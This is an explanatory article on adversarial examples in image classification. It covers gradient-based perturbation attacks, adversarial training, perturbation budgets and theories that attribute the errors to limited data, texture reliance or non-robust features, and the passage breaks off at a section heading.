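# Why imperceptible changes fool image classifiers: too little data, reliance on texture, or features people do not use

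## What happens when an imperceptible change fools an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps using numbers set by training on labelled photographs. A network can correctly classify most photographs it has never processed before. But a carefully computed change to one of these photographs, imperceptible to a person, can make the network choose a wrong class, often with near certainty. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example and the change a perturbation.

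In *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial for machine-learning researchers, Mądry and Kolter start with a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. They add a pattern that looks like noise, multiplied by 0.005 to make it faint, and the network labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence.

Why this happens is still an open question. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) surveyed the research and found no explanation that the field fully accepted. In February 2026, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* still described the earlier theoretical work as "some attempts to explain the phenomenon". One proposal is that the training set is too small. Another is that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, and a third is that networks use predictive patterns to which people are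 not sensitive. Competing explanations attribute the errors to the network and the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, rather than to the data.

### From pixels to an answer

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, with each photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. Each image is therefore 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. In a University of Michigan lecture, Johnson (2022) describes the simplest classifier for these images. It multiplies the 3,072 numbers by a table of weights with ten rows, adds a constant to each result to get ten class scores, and picks the class with the highest score. A neural network applies many layers of such multiplications, with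 a nonlinear step between layers, such as setting negative numbers to zero, and also produces ten scores. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network's "confidence" is the probability it gives to the class it picks.

The weights start out random. During training, the computer runs labelled images through the network and calculates a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. It also calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how much the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Standard training uses only unaltered images. Afterwards, the developers test the network on images they held back, and the share it classifies correctly is its clean accuracy.

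Clean accuracy is an average over naturally occurring images, so it does not measure how a classifier performs on the worst image near each one. If each of a photograph's 3,072 values can change by up to eight steps on the 0–255 scale, the photograph has roughly 10<sup>3,780</sup> near neighbours. A test set of 10,000 photographs contains practically none of them. A classifier could therefore get a perfect test score and still be wrong on at least one neighbour of every test photograph. Mądry and Kolter call adversarial noise a "needle in a haystack" because its existence does not conflict with anything that standard training optimises.

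### How small is small?

To study the problem, researchers must limit how much an attacker may change an image. They call this limit the perturbation budget, or epsilon (ε). Under the L-infinity norm, the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so an attacker may alter all 3,072 values as long as none changes by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, it applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so an attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

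*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks classifiers by their resistance to attack, and its limits on the size of a change have become the usual ones. For CIFAR-10, the L-infinity limit is 8/255, which is eight brightness steps or about 3% of the full range. The L2 limit is 0.5, which comes to a little over two brightness steps per value if the change is spread evenly over the image. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs, the L-infinity limit is 4/255. All these limits are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters the true class of the picture.

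A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still gets right under the worst perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of realistic size. As Croce and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no efficient method is known. Researchers instead attack each image as strongly as they can and count the images the classifier still gets right. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the classifier on more images. Many defences that looked good against weak attacks later failed against stronger ones. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run in sequence, each applied only to the images the classifier still gets right after the earlier attacks.

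*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls the standard 8/255 change "unrealistically strong" because even simple detection software picks out the attacked images almost perfectly. It adds that results on tiny CIFAR-10 pictures do not carry over well to higher resolutions. These are serious objections for someone who wants to protect a deployed system. They matter less for explaining why classifiers are fooled, because a change with no bearing on what the picture shows can still determine the classifier's answer, whether or not other software could flag it.

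### Which pixels to change

An attacker can find an imperceptible change that fools the network by using gradients, which are also used to train it. During training, the images stay fixed and the gradient shows how each weight affects the loss. Mądry and Kolter point out that one can also hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the image. This gradient shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value raises the loss, and by how much. To make the network choose a particular wrong class, the attacker finds which changes raise that class's score.

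Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, boiled this down to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct class, *θ* the network's weights, *L* the loss and *δ* the perturbation. Only the sign of each gradient entry matters, because an L-infinity limit lets every pixel value change by the maximum amount. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

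Such a step can change a class score far more than a random change of the same size. In a simple case, the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 inputs, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker adds 8/255 (about 0.0314) to every input with a positive weight and subtracts it from every input with a negative one. Each input then contributes only 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314, but all 3,072 contributions raise the score, so they add up to about 0.96. If coin flips choose the signs instead, each input changes by the same amount, but the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of √3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017. The chance that a random pattern raises the score by even 0.1 is less than one in a hundred million.

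If the correct class was ahead by 0.5 and its score does not change, raising the wrong class's score by 0.96 flips the answer. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, larger weights soon produce confident errors too. With weights five times as large, the shift is 4.8, which moves a choice between two classes from even odds to 99%. Under the L2 budget of 0.5, the original score can move by about 0.28.

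Goodfellow and colleagues show that, in general, changing each of *n* inputs by at most ε can shift the score by up to ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average weight size. The maximum shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when the change to each pixel stays the same. It is larger than the shift from a random perturbation by a factor of the square root of *n*, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a similar square-root relation for linear classifiers in general. It also shows that an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the available directions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the optimal one, which may well remain invisible in a detailed photograph.

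Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not weighted sums, are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to be the main reason imperceptible changes fool them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this based on measurements.

### The discovery in 2013

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) drew the attention of deep-network researchers to the phenomenon. Mądry and Kolter list earlier work on attacking trained classifiers, going back to 2004, and credit the 2013 finding to both Szegedy's team and Biggio and colleagues. At the time, researchers usually assumed that if a network classified new photographs well, very small changes to those photographs would not alter its answers. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by searching for the smallest change to an image, measured by L2 length, that would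 make the network choose a given wrong class while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they approximated the solution with a standard numerical optimiser.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tested several small networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, and a very large network that learned its features from unlabelled YouTube images. The paper reports that every image tested had a barely distinguishable version that the network got wrong. One figure shows quite different photographs, picked at random, that AlexNet labels "ostrich" after the change.

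One digit network misclassified 2% of unaltered test digits and 100% of attacked ones. The error rate reached 100% because the optimiser kept going until it had succeeded on every digit, but the changes it needed were surprisingly small. They averaged about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Szegedy and colleagues said they had no deep understanding of the cause and offered only a guess. Adversarial examples might be so improbable that a test set never contains one, and yet lie close to every image, much as there is a rational number arbitrarily close to any point on the number line.

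### Training against the attack

If standard training never shows a network the altered images that fool it, one can add them to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on an equal mix of clean images and images attacked with their one-step method, recomputing the attacks as the network changed. Its error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this practice, adversarial training, the form it has kept. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small. They look for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

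$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum in the formula is an attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images with their original, correct labels. The computer alternates between the two, so each attack is computed against the updated network. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the scheme depends on PGD coming close. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and found that the runs ended at different perturbations with nearly the same loss. It is therefore unlikely, though not impossible, that gradient methods keep missing a much more damaging perturbation.

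The success of adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training, and also on the size of the network. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained only against the one-step attack overfitted to it and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks that could learn the clean task well enough sometimes collapsed under adversarial training and gave the same answer to every image.

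In 2017, a wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after standard training. After adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues measured 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under their hardest PGD attack, with changes to each pixel value limited to 8/255 of the full range. Later work, much of it using extra training images, has raised accuracy under attack to well above 60%. Adversarial training still helps a lot, but it falls well short of solving the problem and lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

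### What an explanation has to cover

Five facts stand out, and a good explanation should make all of them unsurprising.

On ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues switched the answer of a network called GoogLeNet with changes to pixel values no larger than the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

Random noise of the same size rarely fools a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise as strong as their perturbations to the test digits, and error rates stayed between 2.2% and 2.6%, about the same as without noise. Accuracy fell to 51% only when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits. Training on random noise also gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on images with random noise as large as their one-step attack was allowed to be, and the attack still fooled them 86.2% and 90.4% of the time, compared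 with 89.4% for a network without such training. General fragility therefore can't explain these errors, because classifiers are fairly robust to changes in almost every direction.

The classifier is confident in its wrong answers, though one might have expected it to be unsure about an image just across the border between two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step attack that changed each pixel value in rescaled CIFAR-10 images by at most 0.1. The error rate was 87.15%, and the network gave the wrong classes an average probability of 96.6%.

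Perturbations also transfer from one classifier to another. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves with no shared images, trained networks on each half, and gave each network the adversarial examples made for the others. At their original strength, examples made for networks trained on one half produced error rates of only 5% to 8% in networks trained on the other, against a baseline of about 2%. When the same perturbations were scaled up from 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of that strength kept them under 3%. Between two networks of different design trained on the same half, the scaled-up perturbations succeeded 96% to 98% of the time. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single, nearly invisible patterns that each fool a network on most natural images and also work on other networks.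 Much of what perturbations exploit is therefore common to many networks and many images.

Imperceptible changes mostly don't affect people. Szegedy and colleagues concluded this from looking at the pictures, without testing volunteers, so the changes may still have effects too slight to notice.

An adversarial example starts from a picture that the classifier gets right, which an attacker then alters to make it fail. Classifiers also make ordinary mistakes on unaltered photographs, where the object is half hidden or seen from an odd angle, or where the label is wrong. People find many of those pictures hard as well. Figures from Mądry and colleagues roughly separate the two kinds of error. Their adversarially trained network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered test images, and the attack made it misclassify a further 41.5%. Only that 41.5% needs a special explanation. Rain, blur and sensor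 noise are a separate problem, since no adversary picks them and RobustBench scores them by average accuracy. Conspicuous stickers and patches can also fool a classifier, but they are separate too because anyone can see them.

### Three explanations and their predictions

One possible explanation is too little data. Five thousand training pictures of cats may determine a classifier's answers on typical cats but leave its answers at most of the surrounding points undetermined, and an attacker only has to find one point where the classifier happens to be wrong. Mądry and Kolter summarise a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues that robust classification can require a significantly larger training set than merely accurate classification. If too little data is the whole explanation, robust accuracy should climb steadily as the training set grows, at least under adversarial training, and should not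 level off far below clean accuracy. Removing texture from the images should make no particular difference, because the remaining cues would be just as thinly sampled. People who look at a perturbation should see nothing of the wrong class in it, because it reflects a gap in the classifier's training rather than a property of the class. This explanation has difficulty accounting for transfer, in which a perturbation made for one network also fools another. Two networks with no training images in common should have different gaps, unless something about the way networks learn makes them fill the gaps alike. Szegedy and colleagues took their transfer result as a sign that overfitting to a particular training set was not the explanation.

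The texture explanation is that classifiers are fooled because they rely on fine surface patterns. In The Register's *Object-recognition AI*, Robert Geirhos, then a doctoral student at the University of Tübingen, argues that networks "learn the easiest associations possible", which in photographs often means small patches of fur, skin or tyre tread rather than the outline of the animal or car. He suspects that adversarial examples have the same cause. A perturbation that slightly alters every pixel can change fine patterns without changing the outline, so a classifier that relies on those patterns would be vulnerable, but a person, who goes by shape, would not. The perturbation might well resemble the surface of the wrong class when magnified. If he is right, training on more photographs of the same kind should help little, because the network can classify those by texture too. Training on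 images whose texture doesn't reveal the class should help a great deal, and a network that learns from them to go by shape should be much harder to fool.

On the third explanation, the classifier has learned patterns that really do predict the label but that people do not use. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, and as Mądry and Kolter put it, "all correlation is good correlation". Robust features still predict the class after any perturbation within the budget. Non-robust features predict it on unaltered images but are so faint that a perturbation within the budget can reverse them. Many weak non-robust features together can be very accurate, so standard training rewards using them, which leaves the network open to attack. If this explanation is right, more data should not fix the problem under standard training, because the patterns are real and would also appear in a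 larger sample. Adversarial training should work but reduce accuracy on unaltered images, because it forces the network to give up useful information. Removing texture should help only to the extent that the non-robust features are textures. Some surely could be, so this explanation and the previous one may both be partly right. The prediction about people is less definite. If human vision does not detect these features at all, the perturbations should not change people's judgements, but if it is only much less sensitive to them, people choosing between two classes should lean very slightly towards the attacker's target.

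## Why might resisting small changes take more training images than being accurate?

The 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 are enough for a network to classify about 95% of new ones correctly. If the network is easy to fool because it has too little data, robustness must take far more photographs than accuracy does. It isn't obvious why, since a child who can tell cats from trucks doesn't need to see more cats to ignore a faint pattern laid over a picture of one.

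Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed that robustness to small changes can take more training data than accuracy, even in a problem simple enough to work out on paper. In most earlier work on defences, researchers had assumed, without testing it, that a training set good enough for accuracy would also be good enough for robustness.

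### Two overlapping clouds

In their model an "image" is a list of *d* numbers, and there are two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. The +1 class has a mean *θ*, which is also a list of *d* numbers, and the −1 class has the mean −*θ*. Each example is its class mean plus independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation *σ* on every number:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

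*θ* has length √*d*, so a typical entry has size about 1. The learner does not know *θ* and has only *n* labelled examples.

A single training example is enough for accuracy here if *σ* is no more than a small constant times *d*<sup>1/4</sup>. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the resulting *d* numbers as weights. To classify a new image, it computes the weighted sum and uses its sign as the predicted label. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with high probability this rule misclassifies at most 1% of new images. Each number carries very little information about the class, but the noise largely cancels when all *d* are combined in the sum.

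Robustness costs more. Let an attacker change every number by up to *ε*. If the learner averages *n* label-multiplied examples instead of using one, the robust error falls to 1% or less once

$$n \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where *c* is a constant. This holds for budgets from *d*<sup>−1/4</sup>/4 up to 1/4, and below that range one example is still enough. The more important result is the lower bound. Take *σ* equal to a constant times *d*<sup>1/4</sup> and draw *θ* itself at random from a standard Gaussian. Any learning algorithm that has fewer than about *ε*²√*d* / log *d* examples (times another constant) then has an average robust error of at least (1 − 1/*d*)/2, which is practically a coin flip. A rule that ignores the image and always answers "+1" does as well. "Any algorithm" includes neural networks of any size with unlimited computing time, because the examples themselves do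 not contain enough information.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, so *d* is 49 times as large for the photograph. In this model, that increase means robustness needs about seven times as many examples, ignoring the logarithmic factor, while one example is still enough for accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose *d* is 10,000, *θ* is +1 in every position, *σ* is 4, and *ε* is 0.5. A robust classifier exists because the attacker can move each number only halfway from its class mean to zero. With ideal weights of 1, a +1 image scores 10,000 on average, and the attacker can lower that by 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000.

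A learner has to estimate the weights. From one example, each estimated weight is 1 plus noise of size 4. Averaging 100 examples reduces the noise to size 0.4. For a new +1 image, the average score is the sum of the weights, and the spread of the score is *σ* times the Euclidean length of the weight list. An attacker can lower the score by at most *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

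| | Trained on one example | Trained on 100 averaged examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a new +1 image | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Spread (standard deviation) of the score | 1,650 | 430 |
| Most an attacker can subtract | 16,450 | 5,010 |
| Average score after the attack | −6,450 | 4,990 |

Without an attack, the one-example classifier's average score is six standard deviations above zero, so it misclassifies roughly one image in a billion. After the attack, the average is almost four standard deviations below zero, and the classifier gets roughly one image in 20,000 right. The 100-example classifier's average is still more than eleven standard deviations above zero after the attack, so it is both accurate and robust.

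The difference comes from how noise in the weights adds up. In an ordinary score, positive and negative errors cancel, and the weights average 1, the value the class difference justifies. The effect of an attack depends only on the size of each weight, and errors in size don't cancel. The average size is 3.29 with one training example and 1.002 with 100.

This problem requires fewer than a hundred examples. By the same arithmetic, the robust error is about 1.5% with five examples and about 0.1% with six. The general lower bound isn't useful here, because with the constants from its proof it comes to a twentieth of an example. Even if *σ* is increased to *d*<sup>1/4</sup> and *ε* stays at 0.5, the bound doesn't reach one example until *d* is about 145,000. The theorem therefore establishes how the number of examples required grows with the size of the image, but it can't be used to calculate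 how many cat photographs a robust classifier needs.

### Why no algorithm can escape the bound

After *n* examples, the best estimate of *θ* is *m*, their average shrunk towards zero to allow for the noise. As far as the learner can tell, new +1 images scatter around *m*, and new −1 images scatter the same way around −*m*.

An attacker with the same examples can compute *m* too. If no entry of *m* is larger than *ε*, the attacker can subtract *m* from every +1 image and add it to every −1 image. Both classes then scatter around zero, and the information in the training examples no longer distinguishes them. This works even if the real difference between the classes is well above *ε*, because the part learned from the examples is within *ε*.

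The formula follows from the size of the entries of *m*. A typical entry is about √(*n*/(*σ*² + *n*)), and the largest of the *d* entries is roughly √(2 log *d*) times larger. When *n* is much smaller than *σ*², the largest entry stays below *ε* as long as *n* is below a constant times *ε*²*σ*²/log *d*. Substituting *σ*² ∝ √*d* gives the bound.

In this argument, one perturbation per class works on many images and against every algorithm trained on the same examples. Schmidt and colleagues point out that their model therefore reproduces transfer, which had seemed hard to explain by a lack of data. This holds for classifiers that share a training set, but Szegedy and colleagues also found transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which the Gaussian model reproduces much less well. In the worked example, two classifiers are each trained on their own single example. The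 best perturbation against one lowers the other's average score from 10,000 to about 9,000, far too little to fool it. Something else must therefore explain transfer between networks with no training images in common.

### When rounding does the work of extra data

The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends heavily on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every number in an image is either +1 or −1 and matches its class pattern slightly more often than not. As before, one example is enough for accuracy, but classifiers based on weighted sums need on the order of √*d* examples to be robust when the allowed changes are small enough for them to be robust at all.

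But here the learner can add a step that rounds every number at or above zero to +1 and every other number to −1. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change a number's sign, so rounding restores the original image exactly. With that step, one example is enough for robustness as well as accuracy. Rounding does not help in the Gaussian model, where the numbers can take any value, so rounding them cannot recover the original image.

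MNIST digits are nearly black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a digit network with a fixed thresholding step, the network needed far fewer examples to become robust. Even with standard training, it nearly matched the best robustness then known against changes of 0.1 per pixel. The original network could have learned this step, so fixing it only narrowed what the network could compute. Building in a correct assumption about the images reduced the data needed. On CIFAR-10, whose colours take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

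### What the photographs showed in 2018

Schmidt and colleagues took up the problem because resistance to attack on CIFAR-10 training photographs did not carry over well to new ones. An adversarially trained wide network classified essentially all its training photographs correctly even under attack. On new photographs, it performed much like Mądry and colleagues' network, with about 87% accuracy on unaltered images but only 47% under attack. On MNIST, the same procedure gave around 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test digits.

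These old figures are still informative because the network's score on the training set was near-perfect. If the network couldn't represent a robust rule, or the training procedure couldn't find one, the network would have failed on the training photographs too. Instead, it learned to resist attacks on those 50,000 photographs but mostly failed to resist them on others. More data usually reduces this kind of overfitting.

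"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" (Schmidt et al., 2018) reports experiments with networks trained on random subsets of three image collections. Reaching any given accuracy took considerably more training images when the test images had been slightly altered to fool the network than when they were unaltered. The difference was clearest on SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, where accuracy on unaltered images levelled off at a much smaller training set than accuracy on altered ones.

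### A gap that grows exponentially

A factor of √*d* is modest, but Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a problem in which the gap is exponential. They reason that a robust classifier for photographs must be possible because human vision is accurate and largely unaffected by small perturbations. They then ask whether a learning algorithm might still be unable to find one.

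In this problem, the first *d* − 1 numbers of each example are +1 or −1 at random, so they are the coordinates of a corner of a (*d* − 1)-dimensional cube. A fixed lookup table assigns a class to every corner. The last number is +*δ* for one class and −*δ* for the other, where *δ* is tiny, so it also reveals the class.

A classifier that reads the sign of the last number is always right and needs no training data, but an attacker can erase that number with a change of size *δ*. The remaining numbers still determine the class through a lookup table. A classifier that knows the table is perfectly robust, because no perturbation smaller than 1 can flip a +1 to a −1. However, the table follows no rule, so the learner can only guess the class of a corner that was absent from the training set.

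For any number of training examples *n*, Prach and Lampert set *d* to log<sub>2</sub> *n*, rounded up, plus 7. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 examples, *d* is only 23, which gives 2<sup>22</sup>, or about 4.2 million, corners. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and no algorithm can average more than 50.6% robust accuracy over all possible tables. Each number added to the input doubles the number of corners and so doubles the data required.

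They also prove that exponentially many examples are always enough, provided that a robust classifier exists and the inputs are bounded. Their method gives each new image the class of its nearest neighbour in the training set. For CIFAR-10-sized images and a budget of 8/255, the theorem requires about 10<sup>3,700</sup> examples. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so Prach and Lampert made a more realistic estimate from the distances between actual CIFAR-10 images. Those distances behave as if the images had about 28 dimensions. Even so, finding a neighbour within a distance of 1 would take at least 10<sup>31</sup> photographs.

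### Five points per doubling

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of data on real images using certified accuracy. This is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. Unlike accuracy under attack, certified accuracy can understate robustness but not overstate it.

The proofs come from the design of the network. In a 1-Lipschitz network, each layer is built so that its output moves no farther than its input, measured by Euclidean distance. If an attacker moves an image by *ε*, the list of class scores also moves by at most *ε*, and the lead of one score over another shrinks by at most √2 × *ε*. If the correct class leads every other class by more than that, the attack cannot change the predicted class. The experiments allowed changes with an L2 length of up to 36/255, or about 0.14, which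 is less than a third of the usual RobustBench limit.

Prach and Lampert trained such networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep the total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and the full set gave about 62%. A standard network reaches 94% clean accuracy on the same photographs. Closing that gap would take six or seven doublings at that rate, or around four million photographs, but the rate will not hold all the way. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), the results follow an S-shaped curve that is flat near chance and flattens again near the top. When synthetic photographs were added, the gains continued for a while and then shrank unless the network grew too.

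They suggest a reason why each doubling of the training set might bring the same gain. If the classifier's answer on a test image depends on the few training images closest to it, the *n*th image added has roughly a 1/*n* chance of being one of them. Those chances add up to the logarithm of *n*, which rises by the same amount with every doubling.

These experiments make several other explanations look less likely. Training longer on the same photographs helped much less than adding new ones, and the gains soon levelled off. Capacity was not the limit either, since one network robustly fitted nearly all its training photographs even at a perturbation length of 1, seven times the tested budget, but did far worse on new ones. The 1-Lipschitz design does not prevent a network from generalising, since Prach and Lampert trained one to 93.2% clean accuracy, though with no certified images. Changing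 one setting in the loss gave the same design 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy, but no setting did well on both.

### Are there faint but useful directions in photographs?

The lookup-table problem is hard because it pairs a faint clue that is easy to learn with strong clues that are hard to learn. Prach and Lampert looked for the same pairing in CIFAR-10 using principal components. These are 3,072 perpendicular directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the photographs vary along them. The first ones mostly capture broad patches of light and dark, and the last ones capture very faint variation. One can train networks on images that keep only some of these directions.

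| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, standard network | Certified accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Deleting the first 512 components leaves only about 2% of the variance, but a standard network still classifies 85% of new photographs correctly. The 1-Lipschitz network does no better than guessing among ten classes. Even the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, are enough for 39% accuracy. Photographs evidently contain faint patterns that predict the class and that an attacker could overwrite.

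By contrast, a standard network easily memorises the strongest directions but generalises poorly from them. With only the first 16 components, it fits at least 99% of the training photographs but gets 43% of new ones right. A data set that combines those 16 with the faint directions and leaves out the ones in between is much like the lookup-table problem, with 86% clean accuracy and 35% certified accuracy.

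Prach and Lampert had to delete the middle components to get that result, though, and the row for components 1–512 limits what one can conclude from it. Deleting every faint direction lowers the standard network's clean accuracy by only 3 points and the robust network's certified accuracy by 1 point, so the 30-point gap between them is almost unchanged. In the lookup-table problem, deleting the faint clue would have reduced both accuracies to chance. Most of the difficulty on CIFAR-10 must therefore lie within the first 512 components. These may contain further faint clues, for instance in combinations of several components, but deleting whole directions cannot isolate them.

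### How much do these models resemble photographs?

Schmidt and colleagues raise two doubts about their own theorem. Relative to the differences between classes, the noise in real images may be much smaller than the theorem assumes. The lower bound is also an average over all possible class means *θ*, whereas a useful algorithm only has to work for the ones that occur in photographs. An algorithm whose design reflects something true about images may need far fewer examples, as thresholding did on MNIST.

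The model also adds independent noise to every number, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, and doubling the resolution mostly repeats what was already there. The relevant dimension *d* could therefore be far below the number of pixels, which would make the predicted gap smaller.

The lookup table is even less like a photograph. Flipping one number in the input may change the class or may not, with no pattern to learn, whereas pictures of cats have a great deal in common. The evidence from human vision also cuts both ways. It shows that a robust classifier exists, but people learned to see from a finite amount of experience, so the robust rule for photographs cannot be an arbitrary table. (Evolution may have supplied part of the rule in advance, which would again be built-in knowledge replacing data.)

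Nobody can simply write down the knowledge a network needs to resist small changes. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image, which greatly improves ordinary accuracy. But when Prach and Lampert trained for long enough, their robust convolutional networks did only about as well as robust networks without that assumption.

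The theorems prove that this robustness gap can exist without any flaw in the learning algorithm. The evidence that it occurs with photographs comes from experiments. Classifiers trained to resist small changes did so on their training images but did poorly on new ones, and their robustness on new images improved steadily as the training set grew.

### Can more data make things worse?

Two theoretical papers seem to offer evidence against this. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compared an adversarially trained classifier with a standard one on two Gaussian classes. They studied how much worse the adversarially trained one does on *unaltered* data. How this gap changes as the training set grows depends on whether *ε* is smaller or larger than *μ*, the distance of each number's class mean from zero. If *ε* is smaller, the gap first grows with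 more data and later falls to zero. If *ε* is larger, the gap keeps growing towards a fixed limit.

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied how more training data affects an adversarially trained classifier's loss on unaltered data. They report that more data always lowers this loss when the classifier is trained against a weak attacker, but eventually raises it when the attacker is strong. For attackers in between, with *ε* slightly below *μ*, they found that the loss falls, rises and then falls again as data is added.

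Both papers appear to contain a mistake in the formula for the adversarially trained weights. The weight *w* should maximise *wu* − *ε*|*w*|, where *u* is a number's training average, so it should be zero when *u* is smaller in size than *ε*. The formula instead assigns the largest allowed weight with the wrong sign. Correcting this halves the loss from adversarial training that Chen and colleagues compute, but the loss still rises and falls as they describe. In Min and colleagues' theorem, the correction removes the middle case. Their simulations that count classification errors directly do not depend on the formula, and some of those still show a range of training-set sizes over which more data increases errors.

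Neither paper contradicts Schmidt and colleagues, because neither measures robust accuracy. The strong attacker is also a special case. Once *ε* exceeds *μ*, the attacker can move both class means to zero, so no classifier could be robust, and training against such an attack makes the classifier ignore the only evidence there is. A perturbation that leaves a cat looking exactly like a cat doesn't erase the evidence in this way, so the weak-attacker result is the relevant one. There, the drop in clean accuracy caused by adversarial training can grow over a wide range of training set sizes before it starts to shrink, so a bigger drop on a larger training set doesn't refute the data explanation. Both papers rely mainly on simplified loss functions and artificial data, and neither tests photographs.

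### More data for which kind of training?

"Robustness needs more data" can be a claim about adversarial training or about standard training, and the two models above give different answers.

In the Gaussian model, a classifier can become robust without being trained on attacks. Simply averaging the examples, which is an ordinary way to fit a classifier, produces a robust one once there are enough examples, because attacks exploit random errors in the weights and averaging removes those errors. If photographs are like this, standard training on a much larger collection would solve the problem.

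In the lookup-table model, standard training never produces a classifier that resists small changes. The classifier can reach perfect accuracy on any amount of unaltered data by reading the faint last number, so training only for accuracy doesn't require it to learn the table. More examples help only if the training also penalises reliance on the faint number, as adversarial training does.

The experiments on photographs concern adversarial training and other training for robustness. Prach and Lampert's curves come from networks built and trained to be robust. Schmidt and colleagues compared networks trained with different perturbation budgets, including zero, at each training set size. Standard training usually gave the best clean accuracy, and training against the largest perturbations gave the best robust accuracy at almost every attack strength. These results are good evidence that adversarial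 training would work better with more photographs, but they give little reason to expect that more photographs would stop a standard network from being fooled. The faint directions in CIFAR-10 predict the class of photographs the network has never processed, so they are not accidents of a small sample.

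## How far does training on many more images help?

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers added half a million images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, then tens of millions, then 300 million. Adversarial training on these larger collections raised accuracy under attack from about 55% to 74%. The gains shrank as the collections grew, which suggests that more images may remove only part of the problem.

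### Half a million unlabelled photographs

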